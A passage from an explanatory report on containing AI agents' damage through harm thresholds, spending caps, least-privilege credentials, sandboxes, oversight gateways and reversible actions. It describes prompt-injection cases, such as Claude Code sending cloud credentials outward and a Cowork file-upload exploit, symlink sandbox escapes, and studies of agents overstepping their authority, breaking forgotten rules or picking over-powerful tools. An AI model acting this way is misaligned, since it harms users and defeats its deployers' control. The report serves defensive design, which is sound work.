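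A spending limit can also miss the worst effect. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that handles invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The company may permit both the vendor and the amount, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody authorised the agent to sign.

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) looked for the worst reachable loss in 26 systems that use AI agents to trade stock options. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. Someone who sells an option to buy shares they don't own has to supply those shares however high the market price goes, so the possible loss has no limit.

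Thirteen of the 26 systems could incur an unlimited loss through their documented order paths, including six of the eight interfaces run by brokers themselves. Seventeen could trade without a mandatory human step. Of the 22 systems able to place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before a trade, and only four calculated the maximum loss and enforced a limit on it. These figures describe what the agents could do, not how often they lose money. An unlimited loss exceeds any harm threshold, so the 13 systems that allow one would fail the review however well their models trade.

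### Comparing it with the harm threshold

The reviewer then compares the largest effect the agent could complete with the harm threshold. An agent can cause several kinds of harm, such as losing money, exposing private data and destroying work, so each kind needs its own threshold.

The comparison has to leave out far-fetched paths. An agent with an email account could send a message that starts a bank run, and a reviewer who counted every such possibility would never approve an agent. Tingvall and Haworth limited their rule to foreseeable accidents, and OpenAI asks for "credible" scenarios. Both words leave room for judgment, and a reviewer who wants to approve a project may be tempted to dismiss an inconvenient scenario as not credible. Writing down the rejected scenarios, with reasons, would at least let someone else check those decisions.

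If the worst credible effect exceeds the threshold, the deployer can reduce the agent's powers or add protection, just as a road authority can lower the speed limit or build a barrier. Reducing the agent's powers can mean removing a tool, narrowing a credential or lowering a spending limit. As an example of protection, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) cites OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, which offers a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage.

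A review can go out of date. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to change data. Similarly, a street can become more dangerous without any change to its layout or speed limit when people buy bigger vehicles. IIHS estimates that at 27 mph, a typical American car has a 30% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian it hits, while a typical pickup truck has a 62% chance.

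### A worked example

When an agent can repeat an action, the size of the loss depends on how long it keeps going. A simple formula, constructed here for illustration, splits the blast radius into four factors:

*B* = *h* × *r* × *t* × *u*

Here *h* is the harm per action, *r* is the number of actions per minute, *t* is the number of minutes until someone stops the agent, and *u* is the share of the harm that nobody can reverse. The formula leaves out the probability of an error because it describes what happens after an error has begun.

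Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $500, at up to 60 a minute. A fault makes it refund everyone who asks, and nobody notices for three hours. The agent could issue 10,800 refunds, and if the shop recovers nothing, it loses

$500 × 60 × 180 × 1 = $5.4 million

If the shop got a third of the money back, *u* would be two thirds and the loss $3.6 million. The table shows what each limit would do on its own, again assuming the shop recovers nothing.

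| Change | Largest loss in the incident |
|---|---|
| None | $5,400,000 |
| Limit each refund to $50 | $540,000 |
| Stop the agent after ten minutes | $300,000 |
| Allow one refund a minute | $90,000 |
| Cap refunds at $2,000 a day | $2,000 |

The daily cap works best here. As long as the payment system enforces it, the cap limits the day's loss whatever the model does, so the reviewer does not have to predict how the model will fail or how fast someone will react. Stopping the agent after ten minutes depends on a person or a monitor noticing the problem.

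*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) distinguishes such a limit from a confidence threshold, which lets an agent act only when the model's confidence is high enough. A model can have high confidence in a wrong answer, so a confidence threshold does not limit the damage. The paper also warns that a limit on each action does not limit the total, because many small actions can add up. In the example, the $50 limit still allows a total loss of more than half a million dollars.

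If a $2,000 daily cap resets at midnight, an incident that runs from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. can cost $4,000. If nobody notices for 30 days, the loss can reach $60,000. Ten agents with separate caps could together lose $20,000 a day, so the deployer should decide whether they share one budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a formal model of a shared budget for agents that delegate work to one another.

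The cap also limits legitimate refunds. It allows four refunds of $500 a day, or 40 of $50. If the shop normally owes customers $15,000 a day in refunds, most of that money would have to wait for staff approval. The shop could raise the cap to $20,000 if it can afford to lose that much. A spending cap also doesn't help customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses.

A simulation in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) suggests that the design of a limit affects how much useful work it blocks. An unrestricted refund agent lost $302 on average. A fixed cap left the agent with about 75% of its authority, on the simulation's scale, but only reduced the loss to $287. A risk budget that held back the riskier actions left 77% of the authority and cut the loss to $147, or to $52 when it left 63%. These are averages from a model with assumed costs, including a charge for wrongly refused refunds. They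 don't measure the worst day, which is what the shop's cap is for. But they suggest that a deployer can sometimes make an agent much safer by removing the riskiest part of its authority.

### Where the comparison with speed fails

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. Nagaraj and Lee, US Federal Reserve system economists writing in a personal capacity, argue that the result cannot be a single number because there is no defensible rate for converting a leaked customer record into dollars or into a breach of regulations. Choosing a rate anyway would hide a value judgment inside a constant. This supports setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm, although the deployer then has to make several judgments instead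 of one.

An agent's limit also can't be taken from biology. A road authority can use one injury curve for a whole country, even though bodies differ and older people are more fragile. But a loss of $5.4 million would ruin a small shop and barely affect a large bank, so the two should put different limits on the same agent. A shop that falls on hard times may need to lower its limit. Even the biological limit in the road studies involved a choice, since somebody had to pick the 10%, but much more of an agent's limit is a matter of choice.

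Disclosure of private information fits the formula worst. Refunds add up one by one, but most of the harm from a leak can come with the first copy, after which stopping the agent helps little. The number of records is also a poor measure of the harm. Leaking the home address of one person hiding from a violent partner may do more harm than leaking a million email addresses. A deployer can't set a daily cap on this harm as it can on money, but it can keep the most sensitive records out of the agent's reach or give the agent access to one customer's file at a time.

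Agents that share a model can also fail together, whereas drivers' lapses are mostly unrelated. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with its own $2,000 daily cap, and each agent has a 1% chance per day of going wrong and spending all of it. If the errors are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day and the company loses about $20,000. More than 20 failures in a day would be very rare. If all the agents share one fault, the company loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $2 million on the other day. The average loss is $20,000 a day in both cases, so a reviewer who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

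Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that adding more agents that run on the same model does not dilute the risk they share. They also argue that when harm is irreversible, neither detection nor limits on blast radius can remove this shared risk. Only prevention can, either by taking the dangerous power away or by reducing dependence on the one model. Part of that conclusion follows from their assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and their numbers are illustrative. A cap on the fleet's combined spending seems closer to the prevention they recommend, because it refuses a payment before it goes out. For the shop or the company, this means comparing the harm threshold with what all the agents could do together.

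### Whether safety may be traded for usefulness

Vision Zero forbids trading lives for travel time, so Tingvall and Haworth treat mobility as dependent on safety. Rizzi and colleagues likewise want authorities to stop setting speed limits by weighing travel time against injuries.

Critics who favour cost-benefit analysis object that an absolute rule diverts money from better uses. The Norwegian road safety researcher Rune Elvik warned in 1999 that more people might die overall as a result. Richard Allsop, a British transport researcher, added in 2005 that people use the roads to live full lives and can reasonably accept some risk for that.

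Defenders of Vision Zero reply that the critics have misread it. If safety always came first, Sweden would have had to close most of its roads in 1997. The policy permits compromises but treats each as a temporary failing to be removed when possible, whereas a cost-benefit analyst would regard the best available compromise as the right answer. Similarly, police forces have limited budgets but don't aim for an economically optimal number of homicides.

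This answers the charge that Vision Zero ignores everything except safety. It only partly answers Elvik's objection, because money spent on a barrier this year cannot also go to a hospital, whatever people call the compromise.

The same disagreement has appeared over AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the cost-benefit side. It applies a 2002 result by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who showed that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. A company that spends more than that on controlling its agents is, on this view, over-insuring. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) is closer to Vision Zero. Under its framework, a failed risk check stops a company from widening an agent's role, however much value the company projects. One of those checks is based on expected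 yearly loss, so a rare but ruinous error might pass it, but the framework also has separate risk ratings and vetoes.

The refund agent shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose the $5.4 million loss has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then $5,400 a year, and the Gordon–Loeb rule would justify spending at most about $2,000 a year to prevent it. That may be sensible for a large bank. The owner of a small shop would reasonably pay more, because this one event would end the business, which the expected loss doesn't reflect. Under a harm threshold, the shop has to rule out the loss however unlikely it is, while the bank, which can absorb it, may weigh costs and benefits.

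The threshold therefore limits cost-benefit reasoning without replacing it. A deployer can accept some errors in return for useful work if the possible loss is below the threshold, but no amount of useful work justifies risking a larger loss. The main weakness is that a deployer who wants to give an agent more access can raise the threshold by declaring a larger loss tolerable. This is especially tempting when the deployer gains from the agent's work and its customers would bear the loss. Defining the threshold by what the people affected can absorb makes raising it harder to justify, but someone still has to ask those people how much they can absorb.

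Very tight limits can also backfire. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work may push people towards tools with less oversight. If a company blocks its official agent from every useful system, staff may paste customer data into private AI accounts instead. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its task. That works as long as the damage the agent could still do stays below the harm threshold. For some tasks it won't, and the deployer then has to split the task or leave the dangerous part to a person.

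## Enforcing limits outside the model

The easiest way to hold an agent to a limit is to write it into the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts work. A prompt might tell the agent never to delete files or email anyone outside the company. The model can still break such a rule, just as a driver can cross the painted median on Sweden's three-lane roads. A limit enforced by ordinary software works more like the cable barrier, because the software refuses the action whatever the model has decided.

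### Why an instruction is not a limit

A model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it opens as one long sequence of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into form fields meant for data and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by marking which part of a request was data, so that the database could never treat it as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection. It is safest to assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model can do anything the model's tools can do.

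Instructions can also fail without an attacker. On long jobs, an agent runs out of room for its history, so the software around the model replaces older text with a summary. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote summaries that recorded the agent's progress but left out a prohibition. They then gave the agent a chance to take the forbidden action while a permitted option was also available. In a comparison across four kinds of work, agents broke the rule in 87% of runs when the summary left it out and in none when the summary kept it. Across the whole study, no agent broke a rule when the software gave it no way to take the forbidden action. Enforced limits are attractive because this result is true almost by definition.

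The same experiment suggests that models usually obey a rule they can see, so clear instructions are worth writing. But some models obey less reliably than others. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an assistant handled an email from a colleague forwarding an outside contact's message. Without an explicit rule, GPT-5.2 overstepped its authority with the outside contact in 65% of scenarios. A rule requiring approval for external messages cut this to 12%. The same rule eliminated violations by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A deployer relying on the rule would need to know how reliably its model obeys it, and to check again whenever the model changes.

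### Credentials that fit the task

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The usual method is to issue a credential for one task, restrict it to certain actions on certain resources, and let it expire soon afterwards. The service that accepts the credential refuses any request outside those limits. This contains errors that fall outside the task, such as an agent cancelling somebody else's job because it has a similar name.

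Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of an agent connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in separate repositories. One common type of token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that, but the user's next task may be to fix some code, and the one after may involve another repository. Somebody has to approve each change in permissions, so people tend to issue one broad token and leave it in place. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

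A narrow credential does not prevent wrong actions within its scope. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested software that checks each file deletion against the scope of a token. None of the 83 attempts to delete files outside the scope succeeded. Because the checks follow fixed rules, Leong treats this result as confirmation that the software works and does not claim that it would resist a determined attacker. But when an intermediary with a valid token requested deletions inside the scope, they went ahead in 31 of 42 trials.

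Least privilege has to cover more than which tools an agent can use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends it to the details of each request, the data returned and the access an agent passes to its helpers. For instance, a refund agent may need the refund tool only for the order in question, and it may need to see the order but not the customer's card number.

A credential that looks narrow can still lead to wide access. Jarmak points out that an agent unable to delete something directly may be able to assume an administrator's role, retrieve a stored password or ask a more powerful service to delete it. Expiry dates can also mislead. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave valid tokens with other services, while cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. A deployer therefore has to be able to stop tasks as well as cancel credentials.

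### Test copies and sandboxes

Software companies usually keep a test copy of their systems separate from *production*, the live version that customers use. This separation contains mistakes made during development, as long as none of the agent's test credentials also work in production. A common misconfiguration is to give the two environments different names but the same password. Jarmak describes a similar fault in the case of the agent that could reach both a database and its backups. The operator thought the two were separate, but one credential gave access to both.

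The company has to pay for a second set of systems and keep it realistic. If it copies in real customer records to do this, it moves the privacy risk to a place that may have weaker protection. The company also needs a way to move finished work into production. In one of OpenAI's examples, a coding agent may propose a change but cannot merge it into the main code, so a mistake cannot affect customers without a second decision.

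Isolation limits what an agent can damage on the machine where it runs. Anthropic uses three forms of it. Code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where it can do little harm but also cannot work on the user's own files. Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer, in a sandbox that allows changes only within the project folder and blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, meant for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to the folders the user has shared. In Claude Code and Cowork, an agent can still ruin everything in any folder it can change, so Cowork also offers read-only access and access that allows changes but not deletions.

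Isolation caused some unexpected problems. At first, Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept the code inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from customers' security monitoring. But a firm outer limit can also make an agent more useful within it. The sandbox in Claude Code reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before every harmless step.

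Mistakes in setting up isolation often involve small gaps. For example, a shared folder may contain a symbolic link, a shortcut to a file somewhere else. If the software checks only where the link is and not where it leads, the agent can use it to reach files outside the folder. In Leong's trials, 34 of the 83 attempts outside the scope used such links, and a simple check of the written path would have let them through. Anthropic found another gap in Claude Code, which read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. An attacker's settings could therefore run code before the user answered. Anthropic reports that, across its products, widely used isolation software held up and the failures were in its own additions.

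### Restricted network destinations

A deployer can limit leaks by letting the agent connect only to approved addresses. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee had entered the request, so the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. A network block would still have prevented the transfer, as would keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't access them.

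The drawback is that an agent often needs a website or software package that nobody thought to approve. Staff then have to handle exceptions, and each one opens another route.

Deployers also tend to misread what an approved address permits. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's key to those servers and instructions to upload the user's files. The network filter let the files through to the attacker's account because the address was approved. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permission to use every function available there. It fixed the fault by accepting only requests that carry the session's own key.

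### Caps and rules at the affected resource

Caps on spending and rate contain an agent's repeated errors. They don't stop a single harmful action below the cap, and they delay legitimate work when demand surges. As the refund example showed, midnight resets and separate counts can weaken a cap. An agent may also be able to reset its own count by opening a new session. Parkinson and colleagues would prevent this by having the software that issues credentials create a session only when the owner starts a task. Treating an alert as a cap is also a mistake, because payments continue until somebody reads the alert.

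Deployers can also place a rule in the system that the agent affects. A payment system can block transfers above a set amount, and a code repository can reject changes that break its safety rules. OpenAI recommends putting controls as close to the effect as possible. These rules can catch a wrong amount or recipient whichever tool or credential the agent used. But someone has to write and maintain them for every system, and a fixed rule cannot account for the purpose of an action. For instance, a payment limit would allow the unwanted contract renewal in OpenAI's earlier example.

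These rules fail when the agent has a second route to the same data. A company may put a limit in the payment website, for example, but leave the database behind it open to the agent's account. The agent may also have permission to edit the rule, so Jarmak includes access to policy settings in the list of an agent's powers. Some deployers use a second AI model to review actions. OpenAI treats this review as advice and says it should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

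### When every step is allowed

Suppose an agent is allowed to read confidential files and send email. An employee asks it to summarise a contract in the morning and write to a supplier in the afternoon. Software that checks each action separately will approve both reading the contract and sending the email, even if the agent puts the contract's contents in the email, because neither action breaks a rule. To prevent this, the software has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

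Revoking access to a file after the agent has read it does not help, because the text is still in the model's context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep a record, until the session ends, of the kinds of access an agent has used. They apply the Agents Rule of Two, which allows an agent at most two of the following in one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change things. An agent with all three could follow instructions in the untrusted text and send out sensitive data.

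Forbidding combinations of permissions in advance can block a lot of legitimate work, because an employee may have good reason to read a file and email someone in the same job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested such bans on 600 tasks written for an invented company with six departments. The software refused any task that required a forbidden combination. In three departments, the bans reduced the agents' maximum access by 11.5 to 13.6%, with each permission weighted by its risk, and blocked 6 to 31% of legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that software should check combinations as the work proceeds, using more finely divided permissions.

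### The Bounded Agents model

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a way to do this when one agent passes work to others. A gateway outside the model keeps a record of the session and checks every action before it happens. Each agent has a scope with four parts:

*S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*)

Here *R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the pairs of actions that may not occur in the same session. When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the sub-agent's role:

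*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both the first agent's scope and the scope of its own role, and any prohibition in either scope also applies to it. For example, if the first agent may read and change a folder, and the researcher role allows reading folders and browsing the web, a sub-agent in that role may only read the folder.

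Each handover includes a budget along with the scope. The budget limits the number of handovers, total blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, work across different domains and compute. A handover can lower these limits but not raise them.

For the blast radius, the deployer gives each resource *r* a score between 0 and 1. The *maximal blast radius* of agent *i* is the set of resources in its scope that it can still afford to use:

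BR(*i*) = *R*(*i*) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ *β*max(*i*) − *β*used(*i*)}

*β*max is the budget ceiling, and *β*used is the amount already spent. Muruaga proves that this set never grows from an agent to its sub-agent. The sub-agent's scope includes only resources in the first agent's scope. Its ceiling is no higher and its recorded spending is no lower, so its remaining budget is no larger than the first agent's. The first agent's budget therefore allowed everything the sub-agent's budget allows. The same reasoning applies at every later handover.

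When an agent delegates, the proof requires it to tell the sub-agent how much it has already used. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. In an example constructed for this report, an agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.6. With 0.4 left, it cannot touch the customer record. It then delegates to a sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.8.

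| How the sub-agent's spending starts | Budget left | Most serious resource it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| From zero | 0.8 | Customer record |
| From the 0.6 already used | 0.2 | Calendar entry |

If the count restarts for the sub-agent, it can reach something the first agent could not, even though its own limit is lower. An attacker could then use delegation to get around the first agent's limit.

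The theorem compares each agent only with the one directly above it. If an agent starts ten sub-agents at once, all ten need to draw on the same count, or together they could exceed what was left. The proof holds whatever scores the resources have, but it offers little protection if a dangerous resource has a low score. Muruaga's default formula gives 40% of the weight to how many people or systems a resource affects, 40% to irreversibility and 20% to sensitivity. Nagaraj and Lee's objection to combining different harms in one number applies to this formula too.

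A second theorem, on combinations of actions, shows that no sequence of approved actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one pair in *X* and the gateway checks actions one at a time. An attack might contain no forbidden pair, as when an agent reads a secret, writes it into another document and then sends that document internally. For such attacks, the gateway can prohibit longer sequences.

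### What the tests found

Muruaga tested the system on 3,154 instances, mostly from public benchmarks. The main security test used AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, so the results do not depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack.

| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
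|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% in all four |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as altering a payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Forbidding certain combinations of actions provided most of the protection against theft. Against destruction and manipulation, the gateway relied mainly on refusing actions that did not fit a task description fixed before the session began. Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14, the harmful action was the same type as the user's task, such as adding a calendar event when the user had asked for other calendar work. The other four used reading followed by deleting, which was not on the list of forbidden combinations.

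On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts at data theft. But of 510 attacks designed to cause direct harm, 60.4% succeeded, because they needed only one action and the agent had permission to take it. Stopping them would require rules about the details of each action, such as the amount or recipient of a payment. The protection against theft was also fragile, since 39.9% of the thefts succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair from the list.

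The restrictions made the agents less useful. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo cases in which the agent completed the user's task. In strict mode, the gateway refused every action that needed human approval. In the other mode, a simulated person approved these actions.

| Domain | No gateway | With simulated approval | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Bank | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
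| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

Over all 949 cases, completion fell by 8.6 percentage points with simulated approval and by 13.9 in strict mode. In the bank, strict mode kept the agent from finishing more than a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. On an otherwise idle computer, 99% of the checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, so almost all of the loss in performance came from refusing useful actions. Real people may be slower or less careful than the simulated approver, so the drop in a real office may differ from 8.6 points.

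Muruaga assumes that attackers cannot compromise the gateway, its rules or the approval service, and that they cannot spread an attack across sessions. The last assumption is hard to meet. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker got past the gateway by reading data in one session and sending it in the next. Anthropic reports that agents carry a growing share of their working material from one session to another, which would make such an attack easier. The benchmarks are simulations, and the study has no data from companies using the system.

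In Muruaga's comparison, Bounded Agents and Progent, a simpler system that enforces written rules on an agent's tool calls, both reduced successful AgentDojo attacks to zero. Progent completed slightly more of the office tasks (88.5% against 86.7%) and banking tasks (59.7% against 58.8%). Bounded Agents adds a guarantee about chains of sub-agents, which the comparison did not test. A company with a single agent may gain little from the more complex design.

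### How much access to give

Noyan compared broad and narrow access more directly. Risk-weighted access fell 27.9% below that of an unrestricted agent when each department got only the permissions its staff might need. Noyan then added a small language model that read each task and predicted which of 15 permissions the task required. This raised the reduction to 84.4%, but 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed and would have failed or gone to a person.

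Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it also granted more unneeded access. Before the tests, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission and be right about at least 90% of the permissions it granted. None of the 12 settings tested met both conditions. The 84.4% figure is also somewhat inflated, because it counts permissions that the system should not have removed.

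Too little access can also make an agent's decisions worse. Jarmak cites a January 2026 Reddit post by a practitioner who had used agents inside a company for a year. The practitioner reported that agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. One person's account is not enough to establish how common this is, but the explanation is plausible. An agent that investigates a failed software update without access to the error logs may blame the wrong component and propose a harmful repair.

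Jarmak proposes deciding separately what an agent may see and what it may change. The agent investigating the update could read the logs, settings and health reports but not change anything. If it recommended going back to an earlier version, it would need a new, short-lived permission for that one service and version. This gives the agent the information it needs without broad power to cause damage.

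Wide read access is also risky, because the agent may disclose what it reads. Deployers who let an agent see more should restrict where it can send information, especially if it also reads text from strangers. For example, an agent that can read all the logs should not have unrestricted internet access.

Several systems try to adjust access automatically. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes AgenTRIM, which limits the tools available at each step, and Conseca, which generates a policy for each task. Parkinson and colleagues propose something more flexible. An agent would start with little access and borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan would use up part of a budget, and the price would rise as the session approached a forbidden combination. If *φ* is the share of that combination already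 present, the price is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *φ*)

Under the Rule of Two, a session with one of the three risky properties has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The software never allows a session to have all three. The agent could see these multipliers and choose a way to do the task with a lower one, but the software would enforce the limits even if the agent ignored the multipliers.

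Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and models left to themselves may choose more powerful tools than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models did so more than 30% of the time.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging an authorization system by its wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks it stops. A deployer can then compare the designs that keep losses below the harm threshold and choose the one that blocks the smallest amount of useful work.

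## Making errors recoverable and choosing what needs approval

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. It may overwrite the wrong paragraph in a folder it has permission to edit, or refund the wrong customer. The harm from such an error depends partly on its *reversibility*, meaning whether anyone can restore the earlier state, who can do so, and how much effort or money it takes. In the formula for blast radius, reversibility determines *u*, the share of the harm that nobody can reverse.

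Users often fail to recover files after a coding agent's error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports gave the outcome, recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40%, some or all of the loss was permanent. People probably post about permanent losses more often than about quick fixes, so the share of permanent losses among all such errors is likely to be lower.

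### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent changes a price in an online shop from $90 to $9. The shop's log still shows the old price, and the agent has permission to enter it again. Doing so before any customer loads the page fully reverses the change. But once a customer has bought the product for $9, correcting the price does not cancel the sale.

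Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The examples are from their study, and one involves Git, a program that keeps past versions of code.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Saving a new version of code in Git | Act, then notify someone |
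| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which someone can delete again | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that contains unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to people outside the organisation | Never act alone |

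The class depends on both the tool and the details of the request, and an unknown tool counts as R4. A deployer can lower a private file edit to R1 by arranging a backup before each edit. If the backup fails, the edit returns to its original class. The classifying software does not make the backup, so the deployer has to provide one that works.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They labelled 333 tools R0. Of the other 203, which change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. The labels describe the tools in the registry, so they don't measure how often deployed agents take irreversible actions.

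The labels are also drafts, written with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His rating matched the draft for 75 tools, was more severe for 67 and was milder for six. The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1, but Sufi placed only two tools in that class. Some disagreements were about who might already have seen a change, or who would have to carry out the recovery.

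Waghmare and Sufi warn that this review does not measure accuracy or independent agreement. An AI system proposed most of the ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. At least one proposed rating was wrong because the AI overlooked an option that writes a file. Still, so few tools kept the R1 label that a deployer should test any claim that an action is restorable.

### When undoing destroys good work

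Waghmare and Sufi found in tests that an undo can remove an error and still cause a loss. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited it. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in every trial.

A more cautious procedure checked whether the file had changed since the agent's edit and, if it had, left the file for a person to sort out. Another compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. This worked when the agent's edit and the later one were in separate paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, it also left the file alone.

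The same problem appeared in Git. If a colleague had committed after the agent did, a command meant to undo the agent's commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added to it later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that checked only for that state would have passed.

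Recovery can also depend on the user's software. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor disappeared in all three.

These experiments were small, used artificial files, and introduced later edits one at a time, so they cannot show how often recovery fails in practice. But a few counterexamples are enough to support the conclusion that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act unsupervised. An undo test should check that the error is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

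### Ways to keep errors recoverable

The most direct way to make errors recoverable is to save the old state before every change. Waghmare and Sufi labelled one database tool R4 because its updates take effect at once, so the database's own undo command can't reverse them. When the test software had saved the old values, a second update could restore them. It ran only if the row still held what the agent had written, so it didn't overwrite newer changes.

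Another method is to hold changes back until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files. The user reviews the changes at the end and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it.

In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage was still pending the user's review and had not reached the real files. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and needed less input from users. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS blocks access to sensitive files until the user agrees.

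Backups help only if the agent cannot destroy them along with the original. Jarmak recommends keeping the recovery path, including its credentials, separate from the part of the system that can fail. Jarmak also warns that a recovery drill can succeed even when it relies on a credential that an attacker could steal and use to destroy the backups too. Git, which programmers often treat as their backup, stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to delete. It also skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or very large.

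With delayed deletion, the agent's command only hides the record, and a separate process erases it after, say, 30 days. The agent must not have permission to erase hidden records or shorten the delay. The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the error, because a 30-day delay does not help someone who discovers the loss on day 45. Keeping deleted data longer uses more storage, though, and may conflict with a customer's request to have personal data erased.

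Staged release limits how many people an error reaches before someone notices it. Suppose a shop takes 10,000 orders a day and an agent's new pricing rule would lose $10 on each one. The rule would cost the shop $100,000 on the first day if it applied to every order, but $1,000 if it applied to 1% of them. Staged release works if the error shows up in the first group and someone is watching for it. An error that affects only a rare type of customer, or takes months to appear, can pass through every stage unnoticed.

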